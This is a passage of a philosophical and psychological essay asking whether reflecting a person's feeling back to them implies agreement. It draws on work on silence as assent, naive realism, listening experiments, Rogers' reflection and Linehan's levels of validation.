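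Some words for feelings imply an accusation. Nobody can be betrayed unless somebody betrayed him, so a listener who says "You were betrayed" accuses the colleague outright. "You feel betrayed" is more careful, since a person can feel betrayed by someone who did nothing wrong. "You feel hurt" would avoid the accusation altogether, but if the man feels betrayed, it describes his feeling less accurately. So a listener may sometimes have to choose between identifying the feeling exactly and staying neutral about its cause.

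Saying that someone is "furious that" something happened arguably doesn't commit the speaker to the claim that it happened. If Tom misreads the calendar, someone might say, "Tom was furious that his sister had forgotten his birthday, which wasn't until Friday." The sentence is easy to understand, even though the speaker clearly doesn't think she forgot. But "Tom knew that his sister had forgotten his birthday, which wasn't until Friday" is a contradiction or a joke. So "furious that", unlike "knew that", seems to require only that Tom believes his sister forgot, not that she did.

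If so, "You're furious that she stole it" takes for granted only that the man believes she stole it. Adding "but she didn't" still sounded odd, perhaps because listeners assume that a speaker shares the belief until something indicates otherwise. In Tom's story, the misread calendar provides that indication in advance. The friend gave no such indication, so the man may conclude that his friend believes it too. But he would then be relying on what his friend left unsaid, as he was with the bare "You're furious", and the same assumptions can be wrong.

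### When silence counts as assent

Philosophers disagree about when people may take silence as agreement. They mostly discuss listeners who say nothing at all, but their arguments are also relevant to a friend who responds to the man's anger without addressing his accusation.

Pettit (2018), in *Two Concepts of Free Speech*, argues that silence can convey contentment only where law and social norms protect people who speak. He called this "enfranchising silence" in the title of a 1994 paper. Without that protection, as in North Korea or Mao's China, people may stay silent out of fear, and the authorities can interpret their silence however they like.

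If Smith was right that we quarrel with friends who don't share our resentments, a friend who has doubts about the theft risks a quarrel by mentioning them. The man can reduce that risk by asking his friend to tell him when he is being unfair, and by taking it well. If he has done so before and his friend raises no doubts this time, that is better evidence that the friend agrees.

Sanford Goldberg starts from the opposite presumption. In *Conversational Pressure* (2020), which Klieber sets out in detail, he argues that we may normally expect that someone who hears an assertion and stays silent hasn't rejected it. He thinks silent rejection is uncooperative because it may leave others with a false belief about what the hearer thinks, and perhaps about the subject itself. He goes further and argues that, since a hearer either accepts an assertion or doesn't, a silent hearer has accepted it,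 and also believes it if the purpose of the conversation is to exchange reliable information.

Pettit treated silence under free speech as itself an act of assent. Goldberg thinks this is too strong. For him, staying silent is more like finding a vase your child has broken and leaving it where the other parent will see it. The other parent draws a conclusion without being told anything.

Goldberg allows many exceptions to the presumption. It doesn't hold if the exchange isn't really a conversation, or if something else explains the silence better, such as politeness, the drawbacks of objecting, or the triviality of the subject. These exceptions cover much of what friends say to each other when they are upset. A man venting over a drink isn't mainly exchanging reliable information, and his friend may well keep quiet to be polite. So even on Goldberg's account, the man often can't infer that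 his friend believes the accusation.

Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, responds to an earlier draft of Goldberg's argument and rejects the presumption altogether. People often save their objections so that others will listen when they do object, as parents do with teenagers. Others are shy, lack the standing to object, or come from cultures that discourage it. Many are tired or thinking about something else. Lackey argues that these conditions are too common in conversation to count as exceptions. The hearer usually can't tell which of them applies, and hardly knows when even members of her own family are preoccupied.

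Lackey also disputes Goldberg's evidence. He cites Martin Luther King's remark that there "comes a time when silence is betrayal" as a sign that people generally take silence for assent. She replies that King was pleading with Americans to speak out against the Vietnam War, which he would hardly have needed to do if people normally objected whenever they disagreed.

In her view, the strength of a person's duty to object depends partly on their social status. A tenured white male professor who hears a sexist remark has more reason to challenge it than a junior colleague who is a Black woman, because he has less to lose and people are more likely to listen to him. She cites an experiment in which Kevin Munger used automated Twitter accounts to rebuke people for racist harassment. People rebuked by an account that appeared to belong to a white man with many followers used significantly fewer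 slurs afterwards.

Status matters in the man's case too. The head of his department could easily stop the accusation, and she may have read the colleague's drafts. If she hears the accusation and says only "You're furious", her reply is more informative than the same reply from an intern. The stakes are also high. Lackey's later paper *The Duty to Object* gives the example of an unwarranted charge of plagiarism, which can cost a colleague his job and career. A department head who knew the charge was false would have a strong moral reason to say so.

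According to the abstract of the published version (2020), the duty to object is comparable to the duty to be charitable, and it belongs to communities and other groups rather than to individuals. If that is right, somebody among the man's friends ought to raise the possibility that he is mistaken, but no particular friend has to. So he can't infer much from one friend's failure to do so.

Lackey seems to be right that silence doesn't generally indicate agreement, but the man knows this particular friend. If the friend has bluntly told him that he was wrong about his landlord, his brother and his last job, the friend's failure to object now is some evidence of agreement. This is close to Klieber's view that hearers have to interpret each silence from its context, and that some silences convey assent.

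Even then, the friend's agreement may be weaker evidence against the colleague than the man thinks. Goldberg defends his presumption partly by comparing it with a common view about testimony, that people may accept what others tell them unless they have a reason to doubt it. If the friend accepted the accusation on those grounds, he believes it because the man told him, so the man would be counting his own word twice if he treated the agreement as further evidence.

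### When a reflection sounds cool

There is also evidence that people often take a lack of agreement as disagreement. In Klieber's example, Ruth tells her father over dinner that she and her boyfriend have decided to marry. Her father looks at them for an uncomfortably long time without speaking, and Ruth finally says that the decision is theirs, whether he likes it or not. None of Goldberg's exceptions seems to apply, but nobody at the table could think that her father approves. Klieber based the example on her own grandfather's silence. Her parents never married, and her mother gives that silence as a crucial reason.

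Research on conversation gives this view some support. Klieber cites Elliott Hoey's *When Conversation Lapses* (2020), which draws on work by Pomerantz (1984) and others suggesting that people can express disapproval by pausing in certain ways. She also cites Koudenburg and colleagues (2011), who found that brief silences in group conversations often made people feel rejected and disrupted their sense of belonging.

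These findings are about pauses, but a friend who says "You're furious" has responded. He has shown that he followed the story, as he could have with "mm" or "so it was on her slides on Monday". To take the man's side, though, he would have to say something like "What a nerve!" If the man has just reached the worst part of the story and is waiting for outrage, a calm "You're furious" will probably disappoint him.

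The reflection would sound even cooler if he had asked directly, "Do you think she stole it?" Answering "You're furious" would evade the question, and he would probably take it to mean no. One of Klieber's referees suggested a general rule that silence indicates agreement when nobody needs to speak and rejection when somebody does. Klieber replies with a counterexample in which Li, after a long comment about a new Volvo, asks Angie, "Do you think I talk too much about cars?" and Angie's silence means yes.

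In each of these examples, the speaker left out something the hearer would have welcomed. Angie would gladly have said "Not at all", Ruth's father would gladly have said "Congratulations", and the teacher would gladly have praised his student's philosophy, if they had believed it. Because they didn't, the hearer infers the unwelcome alternative. A man who is furious with his colleague would welcome hearing "She stole it". A friend who doesn't say so, when it would have been so easy, may seem to have doubts.

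Reflecting a feeling without comment should suggest agreement mainly when the listener could easily have expressed doubt, for instance if the listener is a blunt friend or the conversation is a businesslike one about what to do next. It should sound cool when the listener could easily have agreed and the speaker expected it. A speaker who knows that it isn't a counsellor's job to take sides may infer neither agreement nor coolness from a counsellor's reflection.

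### Cancelling the agreement

Grice noticed that speakers can cancel a conversational implicature without contradicting themselves. Someone can say, "Some athletes smoke. Indeed, all do." Barb could have added that she might be able to leave work early, and Alan would not have concluded that she was missing the party. The context can also cancel an implicature, as when the speaker obviously knows no more than he has said.

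The friend could naturally reply, "You're furious. I can't tell whether she took it." If the man heard agreement only because his friend raised no doubt, he should now stop hearing it. He should still think that his friend has recognised his anger, because his friend told him outright that he was furious.

The test also helps to settle whether a friend who says "You're furious that she stole it" is accepting that she stole it or only that the man believes she did. A speaker can't cancel an implicature that belongs to the meaning of the words. If the friend's words commit him to accepting that she stole it, adding "I can't tell whether she did" should sound like a contradiction or a retreat. If they commit him only to the man's belief, the addition should sound natural, especially if he has already mentioned that he has heard only one side.

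The result would be less informative if the man stopped hearing agreement, because "I can't tell" may do more than cancel an implicature. People also use it as a polite way of saying "I don't think so", so the man may now hear disagreement where his friend meant to express none. It would be more informative if he still heard agreement, because he could no longer be inferring it from the absence of doubt when his friend has just expressed some. If his friend was visibly angry as he spoke, Smith's account might explain why the impression survived. If his friend was calm and the man still thought they agreed about the colleague, the explanation would have to lie in what he thinks being understood involves.

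## The view that people take understanding to include agreement

A man who is angry at a colleague may hear agreement when his feeling is reflected back, because he assumes that anyone who really understood what happened would see it as he does. When his friend says "You're furious", he concludes that the friend understands and therefore agrees with him about the colleague. The friend doesn't have to be angry too, or to have implied agreement by not objecting. A stranger on a train could have the same effect, despite knowing nothing about the office and having no duty to speak up.

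### Naive realism

Psychologists call this assumption naive realism. Lee Ross and Andrew Ward described it in the 1990s as a set of connected beliefs. People think they see the world objectively, and they expect others who have the same information and think about it rationally to reach the same conclusions. When someone disagrees, they put it down to ignorance, irrationality or bias.

The man believes he saw his idea on her slides, much as he might have seen his coat on her chair. He doesn't regard the theft as his interpretation of a lunch and some slides. If his friend looks doubtful, he assumes his friend hasn't grasped how closely the slides matched what he said at lunch, so he explains it again.

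Ross thought this assumption made people too hopeful about dialogue between enemies. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, he described a common belief that if our opponents would only listen, we could tell them how things really are and they would agree. When they do listen and still disagree, we decide they are biased.

So naive realists expect people who understand them to agree only if those people are also reasonable and fair. If the colleague's best friend says "You're furious", the man can accept that she has understood him perfectly and still expect her to take the colleague's side. He should hear such a remark as agreement mainly when it comes from someone he considers fair-minded, which presumably includes most of his friends.

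If he hears agreement for this reason, it can't support his accusation, because he inferred the agreement from the accusation. He assumed that any fair person who understood the facts would see a theft, which is true only if there was one.

A man who is certain of the theft may still worry that other people will think he is making a fuss. Having his feeling reflected back may relieve that worry, and he may take the relief as proof that he was right. This is one possible answer to the objection that naive realism explains the feeling of confirmation only in people who hardly need it, because people who are certain have little left to confirm, and people who have doubts would not be expected to assume that everyone who understands them will agree.

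### Rating listeners who disagree

The main experimental evidence concerns people who learn that a listener disagrees with them. In *Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening*, Ren and Schaumberg (2024) ran 11 studies with 3,396 adults. In each study, a speaker shared their views with a listener. The researchers either kept the listener's behaviour constant or varied it deliberately, and the speaker found out only afterwards whether the listener agreed. Speakers consistently rated those who disagreed as worse listeners.

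Young (2024), in *Disagreement is often mistaken for bad listening*, describes an initial study in which students talked about campus life over video with a trained actor, who made eye contact, nodded now and then, and said things like "makes sense" and "OK". Afterwards each student read a short form supposedly filled in by the listener. Every form said that the listener had understood the student and found them thoughtful, but some said the listener strongly agreed with the student's views and others that the listener strongly disagreed. The students generally thought the actors had listened well, but they rated those who agreed as more attentive.

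The encouraging remarks make this result harder to interpret. Someone who says "makes sense" and then writes that he strongly disagrees may seem to have been pretending, and the students may have rated him lower for that. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Ren and Schaumberg also found the effect when speakers recorded their views for a reviewer to hear later, so nobody was encouraging them as they spoke.

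Another study used a hiring exercise with 388 participants, in which speakers recommended one of two job candidates, according to Such Science's *When “You’re Not Listening!” Really Means “You Don’t Agree with Me!”*. Speakers thought that listeners who agreed with their recommendation had listened better, understood them better and been more engaged.

The simplest alternative explanation is that people like those who agree with them, and rate those they like more generously. Ren and Schaumberg therefore adjusted for other positive impressions of the listener, such as likability, and the difference in listening ratings remained. This makes the alternative less likely, though the adjustment depends on how well liking was measured.

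A further hiring study tested for naive realism itself, and participants thought that people who agreed with them were better at processing information. Ren and Schaumberg use naive realism to explain why speakers see disagreement as poor listening in *Disagreement Is a Short-Hand for Poor Listening*, a working paper covering seven studies with 2,090 participants. They argue that speakers believe their own views are correct, and so assume that a listener who reaches a different view has handled the information badly. The effect held for both moral and non-moral topics, which matters here because an accusation of theft is a moral claim.

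Some of this could be reasonable. People can nod without paying attention, and a speaker with excellent arguments has some reason to suspect that a person who rejects them missed something. If the man had a dated email in which the colleague thanked him for the idea, he would be right to wonder whether a friend who still doubted the theft had been listening.

The researchers tried to make the effect disappear by training some listeners to listen badly, Schaumberg told Knowledge at Wharton. These listeners looked around and at their phones and showed no sign of understanding. When they agreed, speakers still rated them above listeners who disagreed but had paid close attention and could repeat back everything the speaker said. Agreement from a person who barely listened may therefore make someone feel more heard than an accurate reflection does.

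In just one study, speakers thought that the listeners who disagreed had listened well. These listeners expressed respect for and interest in the speaker's perspective, and explained in general terms why they disagreed. But the speakers took this as a sign of partial agreement. Ren and Schaumberg conclude that it may be "prohibitively difficult" to convey both that you disagree and that you were listening.

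### Whether people reason in the other direction

In most of these results, people infer from a listener's disagreement that the listener listened poorly. Someone who hears agreement in a reflection reasons in the other direction, inferring from the listener's understanding that the listener agrees.

"Whoever disagrees has not understood" and "whoever understands agrees" are logically equivalent, because both rule out the same person, a listener who understands and disagrees. So if the man strictly believes that people who disagree with him haven't understood, anything that proves his friend understands, including a good enough reflection, also proves that his friend agrees.

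But people rarely hold such beliefs without exceptions, and once there are exceptions, one can be a good rule while the other is a poor one. Suppose the man imagines telling his story to 100 people, and expects them to react like this:

| | Agree that she stole it | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Understand him** | 10 | 10 |
| **Don't understand him** | 5 | 75 |

Of the 85 people who disagree, 75 haven't understood him, so he'll be right almost nine times out of ten if he attributes a disagreement to misunderstanding. But of the 20 people who understand him, only 10 agree, so he can't safely infer agreement from understanding, even though understanding raises the chance of agreement from 15 per cent to 50. Whenever understanding makes agreement more likely, disagreement also makes misunderstanding more likely, but one inference can be stronger than the other.

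People can also fail to draw a conclusion that follows from what they believe. Someone who snaps "You're not listening!" at everyone who contradicts him may never have considered what it means when a person listens closely without saying whether they agree.

The high ratings for distracted listeners who agreed involve a further inference, from agreement to understanding, which isn't equivalent to either of the others. Even if everyone who understood the man agreed with him, plenty of people could agree without having understood, because they dislike the colleague or want to get off the phone. A naive realist might overlook these people. If he thinks the right answer is obvious from the facts, he may assume that anyone who reached it must have understood the facts.

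There is some evidence that people infer agreement from understanding, which is the inference that matters for reflection. In the study with respectful listeners, Such Science reports, speakers thought that a listener who disagreed with them disagreed less if the listener showed signs of good listening, such as acknowledging the speaker's views. Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to understand*, found something similar in four experiments, one with videos and three with live conversations. Speakers thought that their attitudes and those of a listener who disagreed with them were more alike when the listener listened well.

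Neither result is decisive. The respectful listeners did more than reflect, and some of what they said may have sounded like a concession. In the experiments by Itzchakov and his colleagues, good listening also made the speakers' attitudes less extreme, so the speakers may have been right that they and the listener now disagreed less. And in both cases the speakers knew that the listener disagreed, so at most they underestimated how much.

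The man's situation is different, because his friend hasn't said what he thinks. Ren and Schaumberg had a similar condition, in which speakers never learned the listener's opinion. Schaumberg says that these speakers' ratings of the listener fell between those in the other two conditions. If people automatically assumed that an attentive listener agreed with them, these speakers should have rated the listener about as highly as speakers who were told that the listener agreed, but their ratings were lower. So they probably didn't assume full agreement, although they may have leaned towards it, and hearing that someone strongly agrees may be gratifying even to a person who expected it.

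The experiments clearly show that people infer poor listening from disagreement. The evidence that they infer agreement from good listening is weaker, and suggests only that they tend to do so.

These studies also differ from the man's case in what the listener had understood. The speakers were mostly giving opinions about things like vaccine mandates, police reform or whom to hire, so a listener who understood them had followed their reasons. A friend who says "You're furious" has only shown that he recognises a feeling. To take this as agreement, the man has to assume that someone who understands how he feels also understands what happened, and that someone who understands what happened will see that she stole the idea. Naive realism explains the second assumption. He may make the first because he experiences the anger and the theft together, so it may not occur to him that someone could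 understand his anger without having a view about the theft.

### Feeling understood, validated and cared for

Research on close relationships offers another reason why people might confuse understanding with agreement. The psychologist Harry Reis and others study perceived partner responsiveness. *Listening Across the Divide* (Saluk, Itzchakov and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a person's overall sense that their partner understands, validates and cares for them, and distinguishes it from feeling listened to. If a woman comes home after a terrible day and her husband hugs her or cooks something she likes, she may feel that he has recognised her distress and will support her, even though they have hardly spoken.

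If people form a single overall impression like this, evidence for one part of it may strengthen the others. When his friend reflects his feeling back, the man learns that he has been understood, but he may also feel validated and cared for, without noticing that he has evidence only of being understood. The reverse could also happen. If the friend brings dinner but says nothing about the colleague, he has shown that he cares, and the man may also feel that his friend is on his side in the dispute.

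How much this explains depends on what "validated" means. If it means that the partner finds the feeling understandable, a responsive partner can legitimise the feeling without endorsing anything. But responsiveness includes agreement by definition if validating someone means accepting their account of events. Saluk and colleagues use the word in more than one sense. They contrast being heard with "being validated through attitude similarity", which is close to endorsement. But in their instructions to the research assistants who acted as listeners, the example of validation is "Thank you for sharing this with me", which neither legitimises nor endorses the feeling. If the man rated only how validated he felt, researchers couldn't tell which meaning he had in mind, and he might not distinguish them himself.

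According to Saluk and colleagues' summary of shared reality theory, perceiving that a partner has the same inner state satisfies basic needs for relationship and so makes people feel better. A closely related idea is that a matching reaction makes an experience seem objective. For example, a person who shivers may wonder whether he is getting sick, but if the person next to him is shivering too, he will probably decide that the room is cold.

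The comparison also shows where the man could go wrong. The second person's shivering is good evidence that the room is cold because he is in the room too. A friend who gets angry at the man's description is more like someone who shivers when told by telephone that the room is cold. Like Smith's account, this explanation applies only if the man takes "You're furious" as a sign that his friend is angry too.

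### Feeling heard by someone who disagrees

If people thought understanding had to include agreement, they could not feel well understood by someone who openly disagreed. Saluk and colleagues tested a similar claim in five studies with 1,624 participants.

In one study, 187 students read five résumés for a manager's job and chose the best candidate. Each student then spent ten minutes on Zoom with a research assistant who always preferred a different candidate. With about half the students, the assistant repeated back the student's reasons before disagreeing. For the rest of the conversation, the assistant kept eye contact, asked open questions and paraphrased the answers, starting with phrases like "I want to be sure I understood you correctly". With the others, the assistant disagreed without repeating their reasons, asked no follow-up questions and checked a phone once or twice.

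The students with the attentive assistants rated the listening at 8.72 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.05 for the others. They also scored the assistants about 27 points higher on a 100-point scale that included a question about how far they had felt understood. They gave these high ratings even though the assistants had told them that they had picked the wrong candidate.

In another live study comparing good listening with agreement, 205 students talked about whether companies should hire students for jobs that fit around their classes. Attentive listeners who disagreed scored 8.61, while moderately good listeners scored 7.57 if they disagreed and 7.41 if they agreed. Agreeing did not raise the moderate listeners' scores, contrary to what Ren and Schaumberg would lead us to expect. Saluk and colleagues suggest that the students may not have cared enough about the topic. The study had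 no attentive listeners who agreed, so it didn't test whether agreement would have added anything to good listening.

Agreement did make a difference when Saluk and colleagues asked 492 people to recall a conversation with someone at work. The researchers specified whether the two had agreed and whether the colleague had listened well or only moderately well. The table gives the average listening ratings out of 9.

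| | Listened moderately well | Listened well |
|---|---|---|
| **Colleague agreed** | 5.12 | 8.00 |
| **Colleague disagreed** | 3.80 | 6.80 |

Ratings were a little over one point higher with agreement and almost three points higher with good listening. People rated colleagues who listened well but disagreed as better listeners than colleagues who listened moderately well and agreed. But even when asked for an example of good listening, people gave lower ratings if there had been a disagreement. That fits Ren and Schaumberg's findings, though the evidence is weaker because people may really listen less carefully when they disagree. In a final study, 253 people each recalled disagreements with a colleague, a friend and a relative, and they tended to remember worse listening when the disagreement was stronger.

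The two groups of researchers differ mainly over whether good listening can outweigh disagreement. One likely reason is timing. Ren and Schaumberg's speakers learned of the disagreement after the conversation, so they could only reconsider what they remembered. A distant look that had seemed thoughtful might now seem bored. Saluk and colleagues' students heard the disagreement near the beginning, before the person who disagreed listened closely to them for several minutes. The disagreement was also gentle. In the hiring study, the assistants explained that they had chosen someone else but that the conversation was about the student's view.

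It is also possible that some of these students felt well heard because they thought the assistant was starting to agree with them. Saluk and colleagues didn't ask the students in the live studies how much they thought the assistant agreed with them. Ren and Schaumberg's respectful listeners show why that matters. A student who rated the listening at 9 might have thought "she understood me and still prefers the other candidate", or "she understood me, so she must be starting to see it". Only the first would count against the idea that people take understanding to include agreement.

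Saluk and colleagues are cautious about extending their results to people who know each other well. Most of their live evidence comes from strangers with little at stake between them, and they expect agreement to matter more in lasting relationships. A couple deciding whether to move to another city, for example, may care more about agreeing than about how well each listened. The man will see his friend again next week, and probably the colleague too, so whether his friend believes him could matter a great deal.

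Even with these reservations, the ratings are too high to fit strict naive realism. If the students had firmly believed that anyone who understood them would agree, open disagreement should have convinced most of them that the assistant hadn't understood. It seems more likely that people tend to assume a listener agrees when they don't know what the listener thinks, and that they can drop this assumption when they learn otherwise without concluding that the listener hadn't understood them.

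Someone who holds the assumption more strictly may react badly even to mild doubt. If the friend added "I can't tell whether she took it", the man might wonder whether the friend had followed the story and start retelling it from the lunch, even though the friend had understood it the first time.

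## The view that reflecting a feeling need not endorse it

Therapists often reflect their clients' feelings, and most would deny that this means they agree. If a therapist says "You're furious" to a man who thinks a colleague stole his idea, she is checking whether she has understood him, and she may have no opinion about the colleague. On this view, a client who hears agreement has either misunderstood what therapists do or noticed something the therapist added to the reflection.

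### Checking whether one has understood

The American psychologist Carl Rogers made reflection a central part of counselling in the 1940s and spent much of his later career trying to correct misunderstandings of it. In *Empathic* (1975), he wrote that the word "reflect" had come to make him cringe, because people had reduced his approach to repeating a client's last words.

He gives an example from a group session in which a man has been making vaguely negative remarks about his father. The facilitator suggests that he might be angry with his father, but the man doesn't think so. He doubtfully accepts "dissatisfied" as closer. When the facilitator tries "disappointed", the man says "That's it!" and adds that he has been disappointed since boyhood that his father isn't a strong person.

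Rogers, following his colleague Eugene Gendlin, says the man was checking these words against what he was feeling as he spoke. Nobody in the room had to know anything about the father. "Disappointed" would have been the right word even if the father had been as strong as any son could wish.

A listener could do the same with the stolen idea and find out that "humiliated" is a better word than "furious" without learning anything about the colleague.

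Rogers defines empathy as sensing another person's hurt, and perceiving its causes, as that person does, while remembering that it is only "as if" one were hurt oneself. So a therapist can imagine the theft as the man sees it without believing that it happened. She also sets aside her own views and values for the time being. Rogers differs most from Adam Smith on this point, since Smith's argument works only if the listener keeps his own judgement.

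*Behind the Mirror* (Arnold, 2014) traces how Rogers revised his account of reflection over 44 years. In 1946, Rogers and Jonathan Wallen told counsellors of returning servicemen not to show shock, disapproval or strong approval. In 1949, Rogers warned against phrasing reflections as flat statements, because that makes the therapist an authority on what the client feels. By 1986, he wanted to rename them "testing understandings" or "checking perceptions". With each one, the therapist was supposed to be implicitly asking whether it was exactly right and inviting the client to correct it.

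This is good evidence that Rogers didn't mean reflections as verdicts. A client can correct "You're furious" by consulting his own feelings, but not "She did steal it." However, Wilkins notes that person-centred therapists, who follow Rogers, don't rely much on outright questions, so a client often has to infer the question "have I got that right?" from what sounds like a statement.

Rogers also recommended reflection for quarrels, where it is hardest to mistake for agreement. In a passage reproduced by the Center for Building a Culture of Empathy, he suggests that people arguing with a wife or friend speak for themselves only after restating the previous speaker's ideas and feelings. The colleague would then have to say, "You're furious because you think I took your idea," before explaining that she had written it down in the spring. The man would be unlikely to take her restatement as a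 confession.

### Where acceptance comes in

Rogers wanted reflection to do more than check understanding. In 1942, he thought that restating a client's remarks without interpreting them would show that the therapist accepted them, and that clients who felt accepted would lower their defences and say more. Arnold compares this to stamping each remark with a "seal of acceptance".

Accepting a feeling in this sense means being willing for the client to have it and talk about it. A therapist can accept a client's hatred of his brother while suspecting that the brother has done nothing to deserve it. But the client may not make this distinction, especially if other people have been telling him he shouldn't feel as he does. If his wife says he is being ridiculous about the slides, and his therapist calmly says that the client is furious, he might understandably think the therapist is on his side.

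The wording that Rogers and his associates recommended could also make this more likely. Rogers quotes with approval a manual that tells ordinary people to say back only what the other person has expressed and never to mix in their own ideas. They may use their own words for most of it, but should keep the speaker's words for "the touchy main things". For the man, the touchy word is surely "stole". A listener who followed the advice carefully would say "You're furious that she stole it", and would seem to take the theft for granted.

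Rogers and Wallen give a similar example, in which a client thinks his wife is inconsiderate. They suggest replying, "You feel that she is pretty selfish." Arnold points out that this reply doesn't really name a feeling, such as resentment. The words "You feel that" attribute the opinion to the client, but the reply is mostly about the wife, whom the therapist has never met.

The therapist also wouldn't find out much about her. In another session, a client says that he grew up in a family that didn't show emotion and that this has caused trouble in his marriage. The therapist asks how long he has been married, which Rogers and Wallen regard as a mistake because it interrupts the client's feelings to ask for a fact. A therapist who avoids even that question can't judge whether the client's complaints are justified, which supports the view that the therapist's reflections don't judge them.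 It also means that a client who takes comfort from the reflections as judgements has no basis for doing so.

Rogers conceded in 1986 that clients would experience a therapist's accurate check of her understanding as a mirror, even if the therapist wasn't trying to be one. His account of what therapists should mean by reflection therefore doesn't settle how clients interpret it.

### Linehan's six levels

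Marsha Linehan, the American psychologist who developed dialectical behaviour therapy, describes in more detail what a therapist may be conveying. She designed the therapy for people at high risk of suicide, many of whom had borderline personality disorder, which involves intense and unstable emotions. Therapists accept clients as they are while also pressing them to change. Much of this acceptance consists of what Linehan calls validation, a word she uses for six different things.

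In *Levels of Validation*, Linehan tells therapists to also teach these levels to their clients, so that clients can validate other people. The first is to pay attention, and the second is to reflect back without judgement. The handout *Six Levels of Validation* explains that a listener at the second level doesn't have to agree with the other person's perceptions or feelings, or even like them. It adds that "Validation isn't approval", which is plainly true at this level. The table shows how a listener might use all six levels with the man.

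| Level | What the listener does | A possible reply | What the reply is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays attention | "Then what happened?" | Nothing yet |
| 2 | Reflects accurately | "You're furious." | His feeling |
| 3 | Puts into words what he hasn't said | "I wonder if you were embarrassed, too." | A feeling he may have |
| 4 | Says the response makes sense given his history or biology | "Your last manager put his own name on your report. No wonder this hit you so hard." | Why he reacts as he does |
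| 5 | Says the response makes sense given the present situation | "She presented your idea as hers. Of course you're angry." | What she did |
| 6 | Treats him as an equal who can cope with honesty | "I'm not sure she took it. How could you find out?" | Whatever the listener really thinks |

The third level takes more skill than the second because the listener has to guess. The guess is still about the man, and if he was too angry to be embarrassed, he can say so. But a guess such as "betrayed" would also accuse the colleague.

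At the fourth level, the listener begins to say that the feeling makes sense, meaning that something in the speaker's past or biology explains it. Explaining a feeling doesn't show that it fits the situation. Someone whose last manager took credit for his work may be quick to suspect a colleague of doing the same, and he would be just as quick if she were innocent. The explanation could even count against him, since it accounts for his anger whether or not she did it, and he might find the reply insulting if he wanted to hear that he was right.

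The fifth level is the one that can involve a judgement of fit. A listener who says that his anger makes sense because the colleague took his idea is wrong if she didn't take it. But people also say that a response makes sense when they mean only that the person's evidence warranted it, as with the swimmer's fear of the replica shark. So a reply at the fifth level may mean that his anger fits what she did or only that it was reasonable given what he knew, and the listener may not have decided which.

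A client who hears "That makes sense" can't easily tell which level of validation the therapist intends. The therapist may mean that anyone with the client's history would react this way, but the client may take it to mean that his anger is justified. Clinicians are right that validation needn't be agreement, but this is clearest for the lower levels. Validation also includes the fifth level, where a therapist may be saying that the client's response is right for the situation.

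The sixth level, which Linehan calls radical genuineness, involves speaking to the client as a capable person rather than a fragile one. This is sometimes compatible with disagreement. If the listener has seen the colleague's notebook, telling the speaker about it could be a way of taking him seriously. So moving up the levels doesn't necessarily bring a listener closer to endorsing the speaker's story.

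### Validating only what is valid

Linehan limits all this with a rule that therapists should validate only what is valid. A reaction usually has several parts, and a therapist can treat them differently. Suppose the man emails the whole department to say that his colleague is a thief. His therapist could say that he is furious and that she can see why, given the lunch and the slides, but that the email was a bad idea and she doesn't know whether the accusation is true.

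The rule is easy to follow when reflecting a feeling, because only the description needs to be valid. It is much harder to follow at the fifth level. The therapist has to know what happened before she can say that anger fits it, and she usually has only her client's account. She could honestly say that his anger makes sense if things happened as he says, but clients may not find the "if" very comforting.

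Some clinicians thought even the fourth level was dangerous. According to The Carlat Report, a psychiatry publication, Linehan caused controversy by telling suicidal patients that their thoughts made sense after everything they had been through. Critics argued that she was encouraging dangerous behaviour and could reinforce it. Psychoanalysts also warned that too much empathy harmed people with borderline personality disorder.

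A therapist can say that a patient's history explains her suicidal thoughts while doing everything possible to keep her alive. If the critics thought the remark approved of suicide, they misread it. The worry about reinforcement is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on the patient misunderstanding the remark. People tend to do more of whatever brings them warmth and attention. A patient could know that her therapist disapproved of suicide and still talk about it more often because the therapist was kindest when she did.

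Greenberg (2023) draws a similar distinction in his advice for friends, *How to Offer Emotional Validation (and How Not to)*. He uses the term "lightgassing" for supporting someone by agreeing with their false beliefs, for example by telling a person that others must have done something wrong because he is angry with them. Greenberg recommends legitimising feelings instead, which he describes as finding it reasonable that someone's situation, beliefs, thoughts and past experiences would cause them to feel as they do. These beliefs can be true or false, so a friend can legitimise the man's fury without accepting that there was a theft.

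In a survey Greenberg reports, about 45 per cent of 148 people said they wanted emotional validation when describing a difficult situation, though we can't tell from the survey how many of them also wanted agreement. Greenberg advises against challenging a friend's doubtful beliefs while the friend is upset. At first it is often enough to avoid agreeing with those beliefs, and to give an opinion later if the friend asks or if it seems important.

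That is kind and often sensible, but the man may take the lack of expressed doubt as agreement. Greenberg's advice avoids this problem only if the later conversation happens, and people who feel better may not ask for it.

### What people find comforting

Research on comforting mostly studies recognising and legitimising feelings together. The communication scholar Brant Burleson ranked comforting messages by how person-centred they were, meaning how far they acknowledged an upset person's feelings and helped the person explore them. The lowest-ranking messages deny or criticise the feelings. Messages in the middle offer sympathy or a distraction but don't discuss the feelings much. The highest-ranking messages openly acknowledge and legitimise the feelings and encourage the person to talk about them. People generally rate these as the most comforting.

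*When a friend is upset, validating their feelings could be the best* (Reynolds, 2020), written for the British Psychological Society, summarises an experiment in which Xi Tian and colleagues tested messages of this kind. They asked 325 married adults to think of someone they had talked to about their marriage, and to imagine telling that person about a recent argument with their spouse. Each participant then read one of six replies. The least person-centred replies urged them to move on, for instance by saying nobody is worth getting so worked up about. The most person-centred included phrases like "you have every right to feel upset".

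The participants rated how controlling, clear, logical and well justified the reply was. They reported whether they felt pressured by it and how angry and critical it made them, a kind of resistance to pressure that psychologists call reactance. They also estimated how optimistic they would feel afterwards and how much their emotions would improve.

The replies that urged participants to move on made them angry, and seemed domineering and poorly argued. Participants expected the most person-centred replies to improve their emotions more. Tian and colleagues attributed this partly to participants not feeling pressured by those replies. But most participants were white, heterosexual and in their first marriage. They were also imagining the conversations, so we can't be sure that they would have felt the same with a real friend.

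The experiment also couldn't isolate how much of the comfort came from reflection, because the most person-centred replies both recognised and legitimised the feelings, while the least person-centred ones dismissed them. To separate these effects, researchers would need one reply that said only "You're upset" and another that said "You're upset, and I don't know who was right". Reynolds also lists no rating of whether people thought their friend agreed with them about the argument.

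The experiment's design shows how little "you have every right to feel upset" depends on what happened. The researchers wrote the replies without knowing what each couple had argued about, and some participants had presumably been in the wrong. A wife would have received the same sentence whether her husband had forgotten to collect their child from school or she had forgotten and blamed him.

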